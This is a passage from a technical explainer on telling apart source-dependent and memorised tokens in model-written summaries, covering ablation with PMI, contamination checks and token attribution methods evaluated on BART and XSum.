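Xu and Durrett tested this by fine-tuning another copy of BART with an empty input and the reference summary as the target, so that having no article was normal for that copy. When both models were run without an article, the copy's top choice matched the original's for 55% of tokens. They call this "pretty high" and point out that most disagreement is harmless. Where a token depends on the article, both models have to guess, and there is no reason to expect their guesses to match.

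That is plausible, but they do not give separate figures for the regions, which would have shown whether the disagreement is confined to tokens that need the source. Agreement also covers only the top choice, while D covers the whole prediction. The check makes it unlikely that the model produces nonsense when the article is missing, but it does not show that the distance for any single token is accurate.

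Any error, though, is likely to make a token look more dependent on the source than it is, because a model confused by an empty input will move away from the prediction it makes with the article. A confused model is very unlikely to give "Khan" exactly the same probability as it does with the article. A finding that a token did not need the source is therefore more reliable than a finding that it did, and the true share of XSum tokens that need the source may be somewhat below 69.6%.

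BART also coped well with incomplete inputs. When Xu and Durrett gave it one sentence of the article at a time, the most helpful sentence was enough for it to give half of the XSum tokens a probability of 0.96 or more. This is another sign that the model tolerates unusual inputs, although one sentence still gives it far more information than an empty input would.

An experimenter who can train the model can avoid testing it on unfamiliar input. Sarti and colleagues fine-tuned their translation models with zero to four preceding sentences, so the training included inputs without context. *Decoupled Context Processing for Context Augmented Language Modeling* (2022) compared two models of the same size, one trained with passages retrieved from other documents and one trained without them, so neither was given an unfamiliar kind of input. The retrieved passages helped least with function words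 such as "the" and "to", and most with words that appeared in those passages but not in the rest of the input. Two separately trained models can differ for other reasons, but the result fits the word types on Xu and Durrett's map.

### The prefix already carries information from the source

"Khan" has a PMI of zero because the prefix already ends in "Sadiq", and the full model wrote that prefix with the article as input. BART's vocabulary splits "Sadiq" into pieces, starting with "S". After "Labour's", the fine-tuned model gives "S" a probability of 0.01 without the article and 0.97 with it, a PMI of 4.6. So the article did lead BART to name Khan, but the PMI is high at the start of the name and zero by the surname.

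*Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (Helm, Daheim and Gurevych, 2025) shows the same pattern for every piece of a name. In Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the character Melquíades reappears after an absence of about 10,000 tokens. The paper compares predictions made with a context long enough to include his earlier appearances and predictions made with a shorter one. The PMI was 1.1 for "Mel" and 0.6 for "qu", but close to zero for the last two pieces, "í" and "ades", because the earlier pieces had already determined the rest of the spelling.

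The ablation is not wrong about "Khan" or "ades". It measures what the source adds once the prefix is fixed, and for these tokens it adds nothing. If the question is about the whole name, the experimenter can add up the PMIs of its tokens, because the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

PMI(phrase) = PMI(first token) + PMI(second token) + …

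For "Melquíades" the sum is 1.7, so the longer context made the full name about five times as probable. Scoring each name, number or date as a whole avoids the false impression that half of a name came from the article and half from training.

Longer units only reduce the problem. If a summary has already mentioned a rally, the Conservatives and London, "mayoral" is easier to predict than it would be in the first sentence, but those earlier words came from the article. Later tokens may therefore look less dependent on the source than earlier ones. Adding up the PMI of every token gives one PMI for the entire summary. This total includes every indirect effect of the source but doesn't show how much each word depends on it.

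### A predictable token may still have come from the source

The article refers to "Mr Khan", so BART may have copied the surname from there, even though it could have produced it from the prefix. The surname is the same either way, so the output alone doesn't show which happened.

Xu and Durrett base their method on the assumption that if the model reproduces its full prediction from part of its input, that part is a sufficient explanation of the prediction, though perhaps not a necessary one. They acknowledge that the full model may work differently inside. They have shown only that a simpler model with no access to the article gives the same result.

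PMI has the same limitation. No probability can exceed 1, so a token's PMI can't exceed −log of its prior. For "Khan" that maximum is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, so its PMI would be practically zero even if BART relied heavily on the article to write the name. A low PMI for a predictable token is evidence that the model didn't need the source, but it doesn't show whether the model used it.

The translation experiments contain many cases of this kind. On one set of English dialogues in which the French pronoun depends on an earlier sentence, the largest bilingual model tested by Sarti and colleagues chose the right pronoun in 83% of translations when it had the context. It was right only with the context in 58% of translations, and right either way in the other 25%. Sarti and colleagues concentrate on the 58% because the other correct answers match the model's default choices, such as the masculine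 pronoun, and are unlikely to show reliance on the context. This is a reasonable way to choose clear examples, but in some of the 25% the model may have used the earlier sentence to reach the same pronoun it would have chosen by default.

More ablation of the same kind cannot settle such cases, because the prediction cannot change any further. Researchers can instead put a different surname in the article and see whether the summary changes with it, or find the parts of the model that copy words and disable them.

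### Doing it with a prompted model

With a decoder-only model, the source is part of the prompt, so the experimenter prepares two versions of the prompt. The original contains the instruction, the article and any markers that separate the user's text from the model's. The second is identical except that the article is removed. The experimenter adds the finished summary to both, runs the model once on each, and compares each summary token's probability across the two runs. *A Context-aware Framework for Translation-mediated Conversations* (2024) made this type of comparison with TowerChat, a chat model for translation, with and without the earlier conversation. Sarti and colleagues also provide a general version of their method as a command in Inseq, a free software library.

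Everything else that carries the article's content has to be removed along with it, including its headline, its file name and any earlier messages that discuss it. The instruction can also reveal content. For example, "Summarise this report on the London mayoral race" would raise the prior for "mayoral" and so lower its PMI, even though the user took the subject from the article. A neutral instruction, such as the one Iyer and Caragea used, avoids this.

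A neutral instruction causes a different problem, because it asks for a summary of an article that is no longer there. A chat model may then put most of its first-token probability on the start of a request for the missing text. "David" would look highly dependent on the source when the model is reacting to a faulty prompt. The effect should fade once the prefix contains enough of a summary for the model to continue, but the first few tokens are hard to interpret.

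One remedy is to recalculate the prior from the prefix alone, without the instruction or the article. Another is to replace the article with an unrelated one, although this makes the unrelated article's words more probable. If a token looks source-dependent under one version of the prior but not another, the instruction is affecting the result and the test is inconclusive about where the token came from.

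Many open models come in both a pre-trained and an instruction-trained version. An experimenter can use the two to draw a map like Xu and Durrett's, with the pre-trained version given only the prefix for one axis and the instruction-trained version without the article for the other. The two versions must have the same vocabulary, or their predictions can't be compared token by token. The map would also mean something slightly different, because BART's fine-tuning taught it the habits of one news publisher, while instruction training covers many tasks. A token that matches only the instruction-trained version therefore need not have been learned from a collection of summaries.

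Deleting the article also moves the summary closer to the beginning of the text, which may itself change the predictions. To avoid this, Vakilian and colleagues leave the full text in place and block the model's attention to the part they want to exclude. In a summarisation prompt, the block has to apply to every position after the article. If an instruction after the article can still attend to it, information from the article will reach the summary through the instruction.

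PMI requires only the probability of the chosen token, but D requires the whole prediction, which is available for models with downloadable weights. If a company shows only the few most probable tokens, the chosen token may not be listed in the run without the article. Its prior is then at most the lowest probability listed, which gives a minimum for its PMI.

### Comparing long and short contexts

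To a decoder-only model, the article in a prompt is simply text that lies further back than the summary. Researchers who study long documents run a closely related test, in which they cut off the distant text and see which predictions suffer. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, define the long-short difference of a token as

LSD = log p(token | all preceding text) − log p(token | the last K tokens),

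where K is a small number such as 64. Helm and colleagues show that this quantity is a PMI. It measures what the distant text adds when the nearby text is already known, and in a summary those two roles belong to the source and the prefix.

Fang and colleagues tested the measure on a task where the right answer is known. The prompt contains many lines, each with its own number, and a question about the number in one of them. The model's reply repeats the wording of the question and then gives the number. Only the number requires the distant text. Most of the number tokens had an LSD above 2, meaning that the distant text made them more than seven times as probable. Most of the other tokens had an LSD below 0.5. LSD alone separated the two groups with 85.6% accuracy.

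Many of the errors were tokens that became much more probable with the whole text but were still improbable, the weakness of ratios that Vakilian's team describe. Fang's team therefore added a second condition, a minimum probability with the whole text, and accuracy rose to 98.2%. Their usual thresholds are an LSD above 2 and a log probability above −2, a probability of about 0.14. If the article about the London rally counts as the distant text, "Cameron" and "mayoral" meet both conditions, and "Khan" and "for" fail the first.

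The result is good evidence that the comparison works, but the task is easy. A model can't predict an arbitrary number from its training, so the tokens that need the distant text stand out. Words in a summary are often partly predictable without the source, and nobody has a list of which of those words depend on it.

In ordinary documents, few tokens depend strongly on distant text. In a collection of US government reports, Fang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of tokens had an LSD above 2, and most had one below 0.5. Vakilian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying tokens that a model predicts correctly and confidently from the full text. They looked for the shortest stretch of text immediately before each token that still let the model do this. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases, even in documents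 of up to 7,000 tokens.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with a map on which about 70% of tokens need the source. Part of the explanation lies in the texts. The last 96 tokens of a government report contain plenty about its subject, whereas an XSum summary is a single sentence and its prefix is shorter still, so the article is often the only place where the model can learn what the summary is about. The measures differ as well. Vakilian's team left out every token that the model could not predict with confidence, and they asked only whether its top choice stayed the same. When they instead required the whole prediction to stay similar, the shares fell sharply, as their results for one of the models, Llama 3, show:

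| Text | Recent text allowed | Same confident top choice | Similar whole prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 96 tokens | 75% | 36% |
| News articles | 64 tokens | 81% | 45% |
| Wikipedia | 64 tokens | 78% | 32% |

The distant text often changes the probabilities of the alternatives without changing which word is most probable. Whether that word then counts as dependent on the distant text is a matter of definition. The output would stay the same if the user always took the most probable word, but would sometimes change if the user sampled from the model's probabilities.

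Small effects of distant text are also much more common than large ones. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) repeatedly doubled the context length, starting from about 2,000 tokens. In almost all settings, each doubling improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens, and it always improved more tokens than it made worse. This is compatible with the under-10% figure from Fang's team, because they counted only tokens whose probability had risen more than sevenfold. A percentage of "source-dependent" tokens in a summary therefore means little without the measure and threshold used to calculate it.

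## Separating pre-training memory from fine-tuning habit

When a model can predict a word without the article, comparing its pre-trained and fine-tuned versions helps show which stage of training is responsible. BART could predict the surname "Khan" even before fine-tuning, so pre-training was enough. If only the fine-tuned version predicts a word without the article, BART probably learned it from the reference summaries. Xu and Durrett's map also has a region for words that only the pre-trained version predicts without the article.

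### Words that BART could predict before fine-tuning

This reverse case is more common on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. The table shows each BART version's top prediction at four points in the CNN/DailyMail summaries.

| Summary so far | Pre-trained, no article | Fine-tuned, no article | Fine-tuned, with article |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie" | "Jenner" (0.99) | "Min" (0.99) | "Jenner" (0.80) |
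| "The death toll, which included 17 tourists" | "and" (0.99) | a comma (0.94) | "and" (0.99) |
| "Danny Welbeck was named man of the" | "match" (0.99) | "year" (0.99) | "match" (0.99) |
| "… U.S. State" | "Department" (0.99) | "of" (0.96) | "Department" (0.99) |

"Min" is the start of "Minogue". Xu and Durrett found it suspicious that the pre-trained model gave "Jenner" such a high probability, when little in the sentence rules out Minogue. The pre-trained model gave "Jenner" a higher probability without the article than the full model did with it. "And" after "17 tourists" is similarly suspicious because a comma would fit just as well. The articles contain both phrases almost word for word, and the most likely explanation is that they were in BART's pre-training data.

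"Man of the match" and "State Department" are weaker evidence, because a model could learn either phrase from thousands of other texts. Oddly, the fine-tuned model failed to predict them. Xu and Durrett suggest that fine-tuning may have made the model forget some associations between words. The empty input could also be the cause, since it can push the fine-tuned model away from predictions it would otherwise make. A version of BART fine-tuned on XSum also failed on all four examples, which fits either explanation.

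Even "Jenner" doesn't show that the finished summary drew on memory. The fine-tuned model would have written "Minogue" without the article, so its choice of "Jenner" depends on the source. BART may have copied the name from the article, or the article may have triggered something it had memorised. The region is therefore evidence of what the model retained from pre-training, but only weak evidence of what produced a particular word.

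### Searching the pre-training text for the test articles

Xu and Durrett searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, to check whether BART's pre-training data could have included these articles. CNN and the Daily Mail print their bullet-point summaries on the same page as the story, so a program that collects web pages picks up both. The validation and test articles in CNN/DailyMail date from March and April 2015. The search covered pages from the two publishers' websites that OpenWebText had collected between March and May of that year.

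A summary counted as present in OpenWebText if it shared more than three seven-word sequences with a page there. By this rule, 512 of the 11,490 test examples (4.46%) and 442 of the 13,368 validation examples (3.31%) were present. On inspection, over 90% of the matches contained large parts of the reference summary. The true overlap is probably higher, because the search would have missed copies on other websites or collected at other times.

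The check makes memorisation plausible, but it concerns the dataset, not individual words. Xu and Durrett name GPT-2, PEGASUS and T5 as models trained on this text, but they don't establish that BART was, or report whether the suspicious words come from the summaries they found. The case for memorisation would be considerably stronger if words like "Jenner" were much more common in those summaries than in the rest.

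A model can also be trained on a text without retaining it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately added test data to the pre-training text. The models memorised and used the data. In a translation experiment, the added data inflated test scores, more so for the larger model. But long enough training on other, varied text could weaken or even reverse the effect.

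### Phrases learned from the BBC

Auxiliary verbs such as "has" make up 31.6% of the tokens in the region of the XSum map where only the fine-tuned model can predict the word without the article, and proper nouns make up 15.8%. Among the words that only the pre-trained model predicted, proper nouns were the largest group, at 37.0%. This is roughly what we would expect if pre-training mainly supplied names and fine-tuning mainly supplied sentence structure.

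To test the link with fine-tuning, Xu and Durrett took pairs of words that BART had written in this region and counted them in the training summaries of both datasets. The table shows how often the first word of each pair is followed by the second.

| Word pair | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| "letters from" | 0.494 | 0.026 |
| "African journalists" | 0.091 | 0.000 |
| "of letters" | 0.001 | 0.000 |
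| "Britain's" ("Britain" + "'s") | 0.586 | 0.291 |
| All pairs in the region | 0.162 | 0.060 |

The first three pairs come from "in our series of letters from African journalists", a phrase the BBC uses to introduce a regular column. The phrase opens 0.5% of XSum's summaries, or roughly a thousand. Across the whole region, the second word of a pair was 2.7 times as likely to follow the first in XSum as in CNN/DailyMail.

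Counting pairs understates the effect of longer phrases. Even in XSum, "letters" follows "of" only once in a thousand times, but after "in our series of" it is close to certain. However, a model fine-tuned on XSum tends to write word pairs that are common in XSum wherever they fall on the map. Xu and Durrett don't give the same figures for the other regions, so it isn't clear how much of the 2.7-fold difference is specific to this region.

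A model can still depend on the source to start a stock phrase. One of BART's summaries opens with the BBC's phrase, then says that the columnist Farai Sevenzo "looks at the challenges facing Nigeria's President Muhammadu Buhari". Only one XSum summary in 200 opens this way, so BART probably would not have started the phrase without the article. Habit could then supply the next few words, until BART needed the article again for the columnist's name.

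### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

BART suits this kind of analysis because its fine-tuning used a single known dataset. Developers of current models mostly don't disclose their training data, and the models learn to summarise along with many other tasks. But an experimenter can often get both the pre-trained base model and the version tuned to follow instructions.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared three such pairs of base and tuned models, all with about 7 billion parameters. The tuned model answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. The researchers then gave the base model the same question and the answer up to each point, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. In the main comparison, of 1,000 questions, the base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of cases and in the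 top three in 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "Here". In an answer about small dogs, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice.

This comparison can identify phrases in a summary that the model probably learned in instruction training, such as a standard opening or a closing remark. It can't by itself show that the rest came from pre-training memory. If both models have the article in their prompt, they may agree on a name because both took it from the article. The experimenter also has to run both models without the article, and can attribute a word to instruction training only if the tuned model still predicts it and the base model doesn't. But *Nudging* (2024) found that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. Without the article, a base model will be uncertain about most names and numbers,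 so a disagreement there may only reflect different guesses.

Comparing rankings also misses changes in confidence. A word that the base model ranks first with a probability of 0.3 counts as unchanged even if fine-tuning raised that probability to 0.99. A base model can also already have summarising habits, since its pre-training text can include published summaries, as OpenWebText did.

How much habit a model picks up in fine-tuning depends on the tuning method. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same ranking on models tuned for reasoning and mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning, which was also used for BART, trains a model to reproduce example answers. In the paper's models, it changed the base model's predictions much more than a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO did, and it taught the model the surface style of the examples.

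### Testing for leaks without the training data

When a model's training data is secret, researchers have to look for leakage in the model's output. *NexusSum* (2025), which presents a system for summarising long stories, reports such a check on its language model, a version of Mistral Large. The model summarised documents from four datasets, and the researchers measured what share of its word sequences also occurred in the reference summaries. The overlap was between 0.66% and 2.00% for four-word sequences and at most 0.15% for eight-word sequences. They concluded that leakage was negligible.

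These figures are good evidence that the model wasn't reciting the reference summaries. They are little help in judging whether it already knew the stories, because it could have retold them in other words. Even altered copies of leaked text can have an effect. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which training on masked or altered versions of test examples raised scores almost as much as training on clean, closely related data.

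*An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) screened its test examples one at a time for leakage, using a method that also works on closed models such as GPT-4o. The method flagged less than 1% of the final test set as leaked. Such screening protects a benchmark, but it doesn't help a user who wants a summary of a famous book.

### Novels summarised from memory

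The simplest test for a well-known book is to ask for a summary without supplying the text, as *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025) did. *Attention Flows* is a much larger test, covering 150 out-of-copyright novels and nine models, from small open ones to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model summarised every novel both from the full text and from the title and author alone, with and without Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. The table gives averages for the prompts without that advice, which made little difference to most of these measures.

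| | Wikipedia's summaries | Models with the full text | Models with title and author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 990 | 763 | 477 |
| Chapters that no sentence describes | 22% | 27% | 42% |
| Sentences that match no chapter | 9% | 5% | 23% |
| Agreement with chapter order (maximum 1) | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The models clearly used the text when they had it. Working from memory, they wrote shorter summaries that left out more of the book and followed its order less closely. The shorter length explains some of the missing chapters, but not why nearly a quarter of the sentences matched nothing in the novel. Not all of these sentences are false. In the human summaries, unmatched sentences often gave background, such as the year in which a story is set. The matching model also made mistakes.

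Individual models differed widely from these averages. Across all four prompts, 27% of the sentences by the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 matched no chapter, compared with 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since half of the prompts withheld the text, Gemini's share when writing from memory can't have been much above 10%.

When summarising *Carmilla*, Sheridan Le Fanu's 1872 vampire story, from its title and author, Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the carriage accident, the General's dead niece Bertha, the anagram "Millarca" and Baron Vordenburg, who helps to find the vampire's tomb. GLM 4, a small model, wrote about a girl named Mary Russell who goes to live with her aunt, Mrs. Grose, and has a friend called Miles. Mrs. Grose and Miles are characters in Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*. Both summaries came from training, but Gemini had retained this story, while GLM seems to have combined pieces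 of other Gothic fiction.

The researchers assumed, without checking, that the novels were in the training data. The summaries shared little wording with Wikipedia's, so the models weren't reciting those. But the models could still have learned the plots from other writing about the novels, such as study guides or reviews, and the test can't distinguish that from memory of the novels themselves.

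### When memory scores higher than reading

In two other studies, models sometimes did better without the text. Saxena, Tang and Keller (2025), in *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B either a whole book or only its title and year. GPT-4o's ROUGE-2 score was 9.7 with only the title and year and 6.4 with the book. Llama's scores were 4.8 and 2.1. Both models also did better without the text on film scripts, but by smaller margins. Saxena and colleagues conclude that both models probably rely on memorised content.

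The scores show that the models remembered a good deal, but not that they used those memories when they had the book. A model that had done so should have scored about as well as it did from the title. Difficulty with very long inputs better explains the lower scores. The models could take in at most 128,000 tokens and the average book had about 139,000, so many books can't have fitted. With the full document, the models also often produced repetitive or incoherent passages copied from it. The models in *Attention Flows* could all take in more than 500,000 tokens, enough for the longest novel in the collection.

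Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can both hold a million tokens. Each model wrote five summaries of each of 25 classics from memory and five from the text, and both models judged every pairing. A book's score could range from −25 (the summary from the text always won) to 25 (the summary from memory always won). The average scores favoured the summaries written from the text, and many books scored below −20. But Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25, and summaries from memory also won most of the comparisons for *Ulysses*.

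The judges chose the more complete summary without having the book to check against, so a summary could win by including invented events. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries themselves and mostly agreed with the judges. They also found that Gemini, when working from the text of *The Divine Comedy*, tended to go through it part by part and sometimes stopped before the end, so the score for memory in that case partly reflects Gemini's failure to get through the text. The prompt told the models not to use anything they already knew about the book, but the experiment couldn't confirm that they followed this instruction.

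The same doubt affects word-by-word tests on famous books. Deleting *Carmilla* from the prompt doesn't remove it from the model, and a summary that has already mentioned Laura, Styria and General Spielsdorf identifies the story. Gemini 3.1 Pro could probably then produce "Vordenburg" with or without the text. If so, as with "Khan", we couldn't tell from a PMI near zero whether the model had used the text.

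Using recent documents avoids much of this problem, because a model can't have memorised a text that appeared after its training data ends. *Beyond the Black Box* mentions researchers who, for this reason, tested models on competition problems released after that date. A summarisation model can be tested the same way on a new article or book. A new article may still repeat names and events from older coverage, so the model may have memorised some of its content.

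## Finding the source words behind a token

Removing the whole article shows that BART needed it to write "Cameron", but not which part it needed. Attribution scores each source token or sentence by its influence on one predicted token. Xu and Durrett applied it to the tokens that their map shows as depending on the source. They advise scoring only the source, not the summary prefix, because the most recent words of a summary always influence the next one and make the other scores hard to interpret.

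### Four ways to score a source word

Occlusion hides one source token at a time. The experimenter replaces token i with a mask symbol, runs the model again with the same prefix, and records how far the probability of the target token y falls:

occlusion(i) = p(y | source, prefix) − p(y | source with token i masked, prefix)

Occlusion takes 500 extra runs for an article of 500 tokens, although each run can score every token of a finished summary at once. It can miss a clue that appears twice in the article. Hiding one copy leaves the other in place, so hiding either may change nothing, and both copies then score zero.

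Attention weights need almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. Xu and Durrett pooled the attention heads in BART's last layer and used the weight on each source token as its score. A weight shows how much the model drew on a position, but not how this affected the prediction. BART's encoder also mixes information from neighbouring words before the decoder attends to them, so a high weight on "minister" may reflect information from another word. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) mentions earlier work in which researchers could often manipulate attention weights without changing a model's output much.

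The input gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to each source token. Every token enters the model as a vector xᵢ. A backward pass through the network, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the rate at which the target's probability p changes as each vector changes:

input gradient(i) = xᵢ · ∂p/∂xᵢ

Multiplying a source token's vector by its gradient estimates the effect of shrinking that vector to zero. One forward and one backward pass score the whole article for one summary token. However, the estimate is only accurate for small changes. When the model is already certain of a word, slightly changing any source token makes almost no difference, so every score can be close to zero.

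Integrated gradients avoid this by starting from an input in which the model is not yet certain. The usual starting point is a baseline b that consists only of masks. The experimenter moves from b to the real article x in r steps, computes the gradient at each step, and averages:

integrated gradients(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · average of ∂p/∂xᵢ between b and x

This takes r forward and r backward passes for each summary token, and on long documents the stored gradients use a lot of memory. The intermediate steps blend mask vectors with word vectors, and these blends don't correspond to any text. A different baseline would also give different scores.

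A small invented model shows how the methods differ. Suppose an article contains two clues, a and b, and either one is enough for the model to predict a word. Each clue has the value 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, and

p = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

With both clues present, p is 1. Hiding a leaves p at 1, so occlusion gives a score of 0. The gradient for a is 1 − b, which is also 0. Integrated gradients raise both clues together from 0 to 1. Each clue's gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0 as they rise, so it averages 0.5 and each clue gets half the credit.

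### Showing and hiding the top-ranked words

Nobody has a list of the source words BART used, so Xu and Durrett tested the rankings by changing what the model could see. In one test, they showed it only the top-ranked tokens and measured how well it could still predict the word in its summary. In the other, they masked those tokens and kept the rest of the article. They also ran both tests with whole sentences, because isolated words are an unnatural input.

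Showing only a fragment of a word would be unhelpful, and if only a fragment were masked, the model could guess it from the rest of the word. The tests therefore show or mask each selected token together with its neighbours, which count towards the budget. Suppose the budget is four and the top tokens in "Burberry bets on new branding" are "Bur" and "new". The first test shows the model "Burberry on new". The second masks those words and leaves "bets" and "branding" visible.

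The score is the loss, −log p, averaged over many predicted tokens. A good ranking gives a low loss when the experimenter shows the model the top-ranked tokens and a high loss when the experimenter masks them.

| Method of choosing tokens | Loss with only 16 tokens shown | Loss with 16 tokens masked |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens shown or masked | 4.61 | 0.92 |
| Random | 3.52 | 2.89 |
| Start of the article | 3.01 | 1.21 |
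| Occlusion | 2.23 | 2.98 |
| Attention | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| Input gradient | 2.19 | 3.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 3.46 |

The loss is 4.61 with an empty input and 0.92 with the full article, which correspond to probabilities of 0.01 and 0.40. Sixteen tokens chosen by integrated gradients lower the loss to 2.08, a probability of about 0.12. That closes 69% of the gap in loss, compared with 30% for random tokens. Sixteen tokens are only a few per cent of a typical XSum article, so the ranking finds words that matter, but they are far from a full explanation of the prediction.

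The masking results are harder to interpret, because masks damage the input wherever they fall. Sixteen random masks raise the loss from 0.92 to 2.89, while 16 masks at the start of the article raise it only to 1.21. Much of the increase in the other rows may therefore come from general damage. Masking the tokens chosen by integrated gradients raises the loss by 0.57 more than random masking does, and masking those chosen by occlusion raises it by only 0.09 more.

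If articles repeat their clues, that would partly explain occlusion's poor result. But occlusion also does worse than integrated gradients when the budget is a single token, with a loss of 1.30 against 1.56 (higher is better). It should win that test by definition, because it ranks tokens by the effect of masking them one at a time. The scoring and the test must have differed in some detail that Xu and Durrett don't explain, so the token-level figures may understate what occlusion can do.

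The methods' results are much closer when they select whole sentences. The single sentence that integrated gradients rank highest gives a loss of 1.68, compared with 1.97 for occlusion and 2.99 for a random sentence. With four sentences shown, occlusion has the lowest loss, 1.09. Integrated gradients have the best average in all four tests, but a simpler method works nearly as well for a user who only wants to know which sentences mattered.

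### Sufficient and necessary evidence

Showing a source token and masking it can lead to opposite conclusions about the same summary word. The table lists the source token that occlusion ranked highest for each of four words in the summary of the London rally, with the probability of the summary word before and after each change.

| Summary word | Top source token | Empty input → only this token shown | Full article → this token masked |
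|---|---|---|---|
| "Cameron" | "minister" | 0.01 → 0.90 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| "S" (the start of "Sadiq") | "Khan" | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.97 → 0.38 |
| "mayoral" | "100" | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| "Khan" | "Jeremy" | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |

Evidence is sufficient if the model can make the prediction without the rest of the source, and necessary if the model can't make the prediction without that evidence. "Minister" is close to sufficient for "Cameron", since this one word and the prefix ending in "David" bring the probability to 0.90. It isn't necessary, because masking it in the article doesn't lower the probability. The article contains other clues, and BART was pre-trained to fill in masked text, so it could probably predict the missing word in "the prime minister" from "prime" alone.

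The masking result also means that occlusion provided very little signal for ranking the words. "Minister" came first by a difference too small to show at two decimal places. Someone who looked only at the size of the occlusion scores would conclude that no word in the article affected the probability of "Cameron", although deleting the whole article reduces that probability to 0.01.

The start of "Sadiq" shows the reverse. Masking "Khan" removes more than half of the token's probability, but "Khan" alone doesn't help the model predict it at all. The prediction probably also depends on context showing that the story is about a Labour politician in a London election. For "mayoral", the top-ranked word is neither sufficient nor necessary, which fits Xu and Durrett's description of a word put together from diffuse cues. For the surname "Khan", which BART predicts without the article, the top-ranked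 word is "Jeremy", which has no bearing on it. Attribution always produces a top-ranked word, so the ranking is only useful for tokens that have already passed the removal test.

### Words that no single sentence explains

One source sentence is enough for the model to predict most summary tokens. When Xu and Durrett tested single sentences, the model given the most helpful one assigned a probability of 0.95 or more to at least three quarters of the tokens in CNN/DailyMail summaries. On XSum, it assigned 0.69 or less to a quarter of the tokens.

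Some of these harder tokens come from sentence fusion, in which a summary combines information from different sentences. To find them, Xu and Durrett took tokens that no single sentence raised to a probability of 0.5 and tried every pair of sentences. An article with m sentences has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, or 496 if m is 32. Some pair raised the probability by at least 0.5 over any sentence alone in 16.7% of cases on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% on XSum. These appear to be percentages of the hard tokens, not of all tokens.

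One XSum article describes an unbeaten season by the mountain biker Atherton. BART's summary says she has won the "UCI Mountain Bike World Cup", but the article doesn't mention the UCI, cycling's world governing body. When BART is given any single sentence from the article, it assigns "UCI" a probability of no more than 0.16. When it is given both a sentence about her World Cup title and another about the riders she beat in the final race, the probability is 0.71. The two sentences probably identified the event as international cycling, and the organiser's name came from training.

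In another article, the dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin says that her horse, Valegro, will retire after the Olympics in Brazil. BART's summary says that Dujardin will retire. The best pair of sentences consists of one about the gold medals that she and Valegro won in London and one that quotes her as saying that the next Olympics "will be the horse's last". Given either sentence alone, the model assigns a probability of no more than 0.01 to the token that Xu and Durrett examined. BART combined the rider from the first sentence with the horse's retirement from the second. The pair search doesn't detect this mistake, since a correct fusion would look the same, but it shows a reader which two sentences to compare.

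On inspection, most of the pairs came from the start of a summary, where the model was still selecting a topic, and were not fusion in this sense. So the rates are better read as the share of hard tokens that depend on two sentences together than as a count of combined facts.

Trying every combination becomes impractical for groups of three or more. *SPEX* (2025) makes larger searches practical by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It handles about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of scoring combinations, and reproduces a model's behaviour up to 20% more accurately than scores for single inputs. But it needs tens of thousands of runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs a tenth as many because it relies on the observation that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. SPEX's tests included HotpotQA, a dataset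 of questions whose answers require facts from more than one document. Answering such questions is closely related to sentence fusion.

### Searching the sentences before the words

Scoring every word in an article wastes time, because most of them have little influence on any one token. Xu and Durrett's two-stage shortcut first runs the model on each sentence separately and keeps the two that make the target token most probable. It then applies occlusion, or another method, only to the words in those sentences. This cut occlusion's running time by 97% and its memory use by about half. It also selected slightly better words, with a loss of 2.71 when eight tokens were shown, against 2.84 for ordinary occlusion. The shortcut fails for fusion, because a sentence that is useful only in combination with another looks useless in the first stage.

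Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use a similar search for large language models. They start from leave-one-out, which is occlusion with whole sentences. They remove each paragraph in turn, keep the paragraphs whose removal has the largest effect, and then remove the sentences within those one at a time. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so the first stage rarely discards something important. They also reuse calculations for the text before the removed sentence, which saves about half the computation, and use a small model to estimate the scores for a large one. Together these steps made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster on question answering.

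Using the small stand-in model is risky when the aim is to tell whether a word came from the source or from training. The large model may have learned a fact in training that the small one can get only from the source. The small model would then assign a high score to a source sentence that the large model didn't need.

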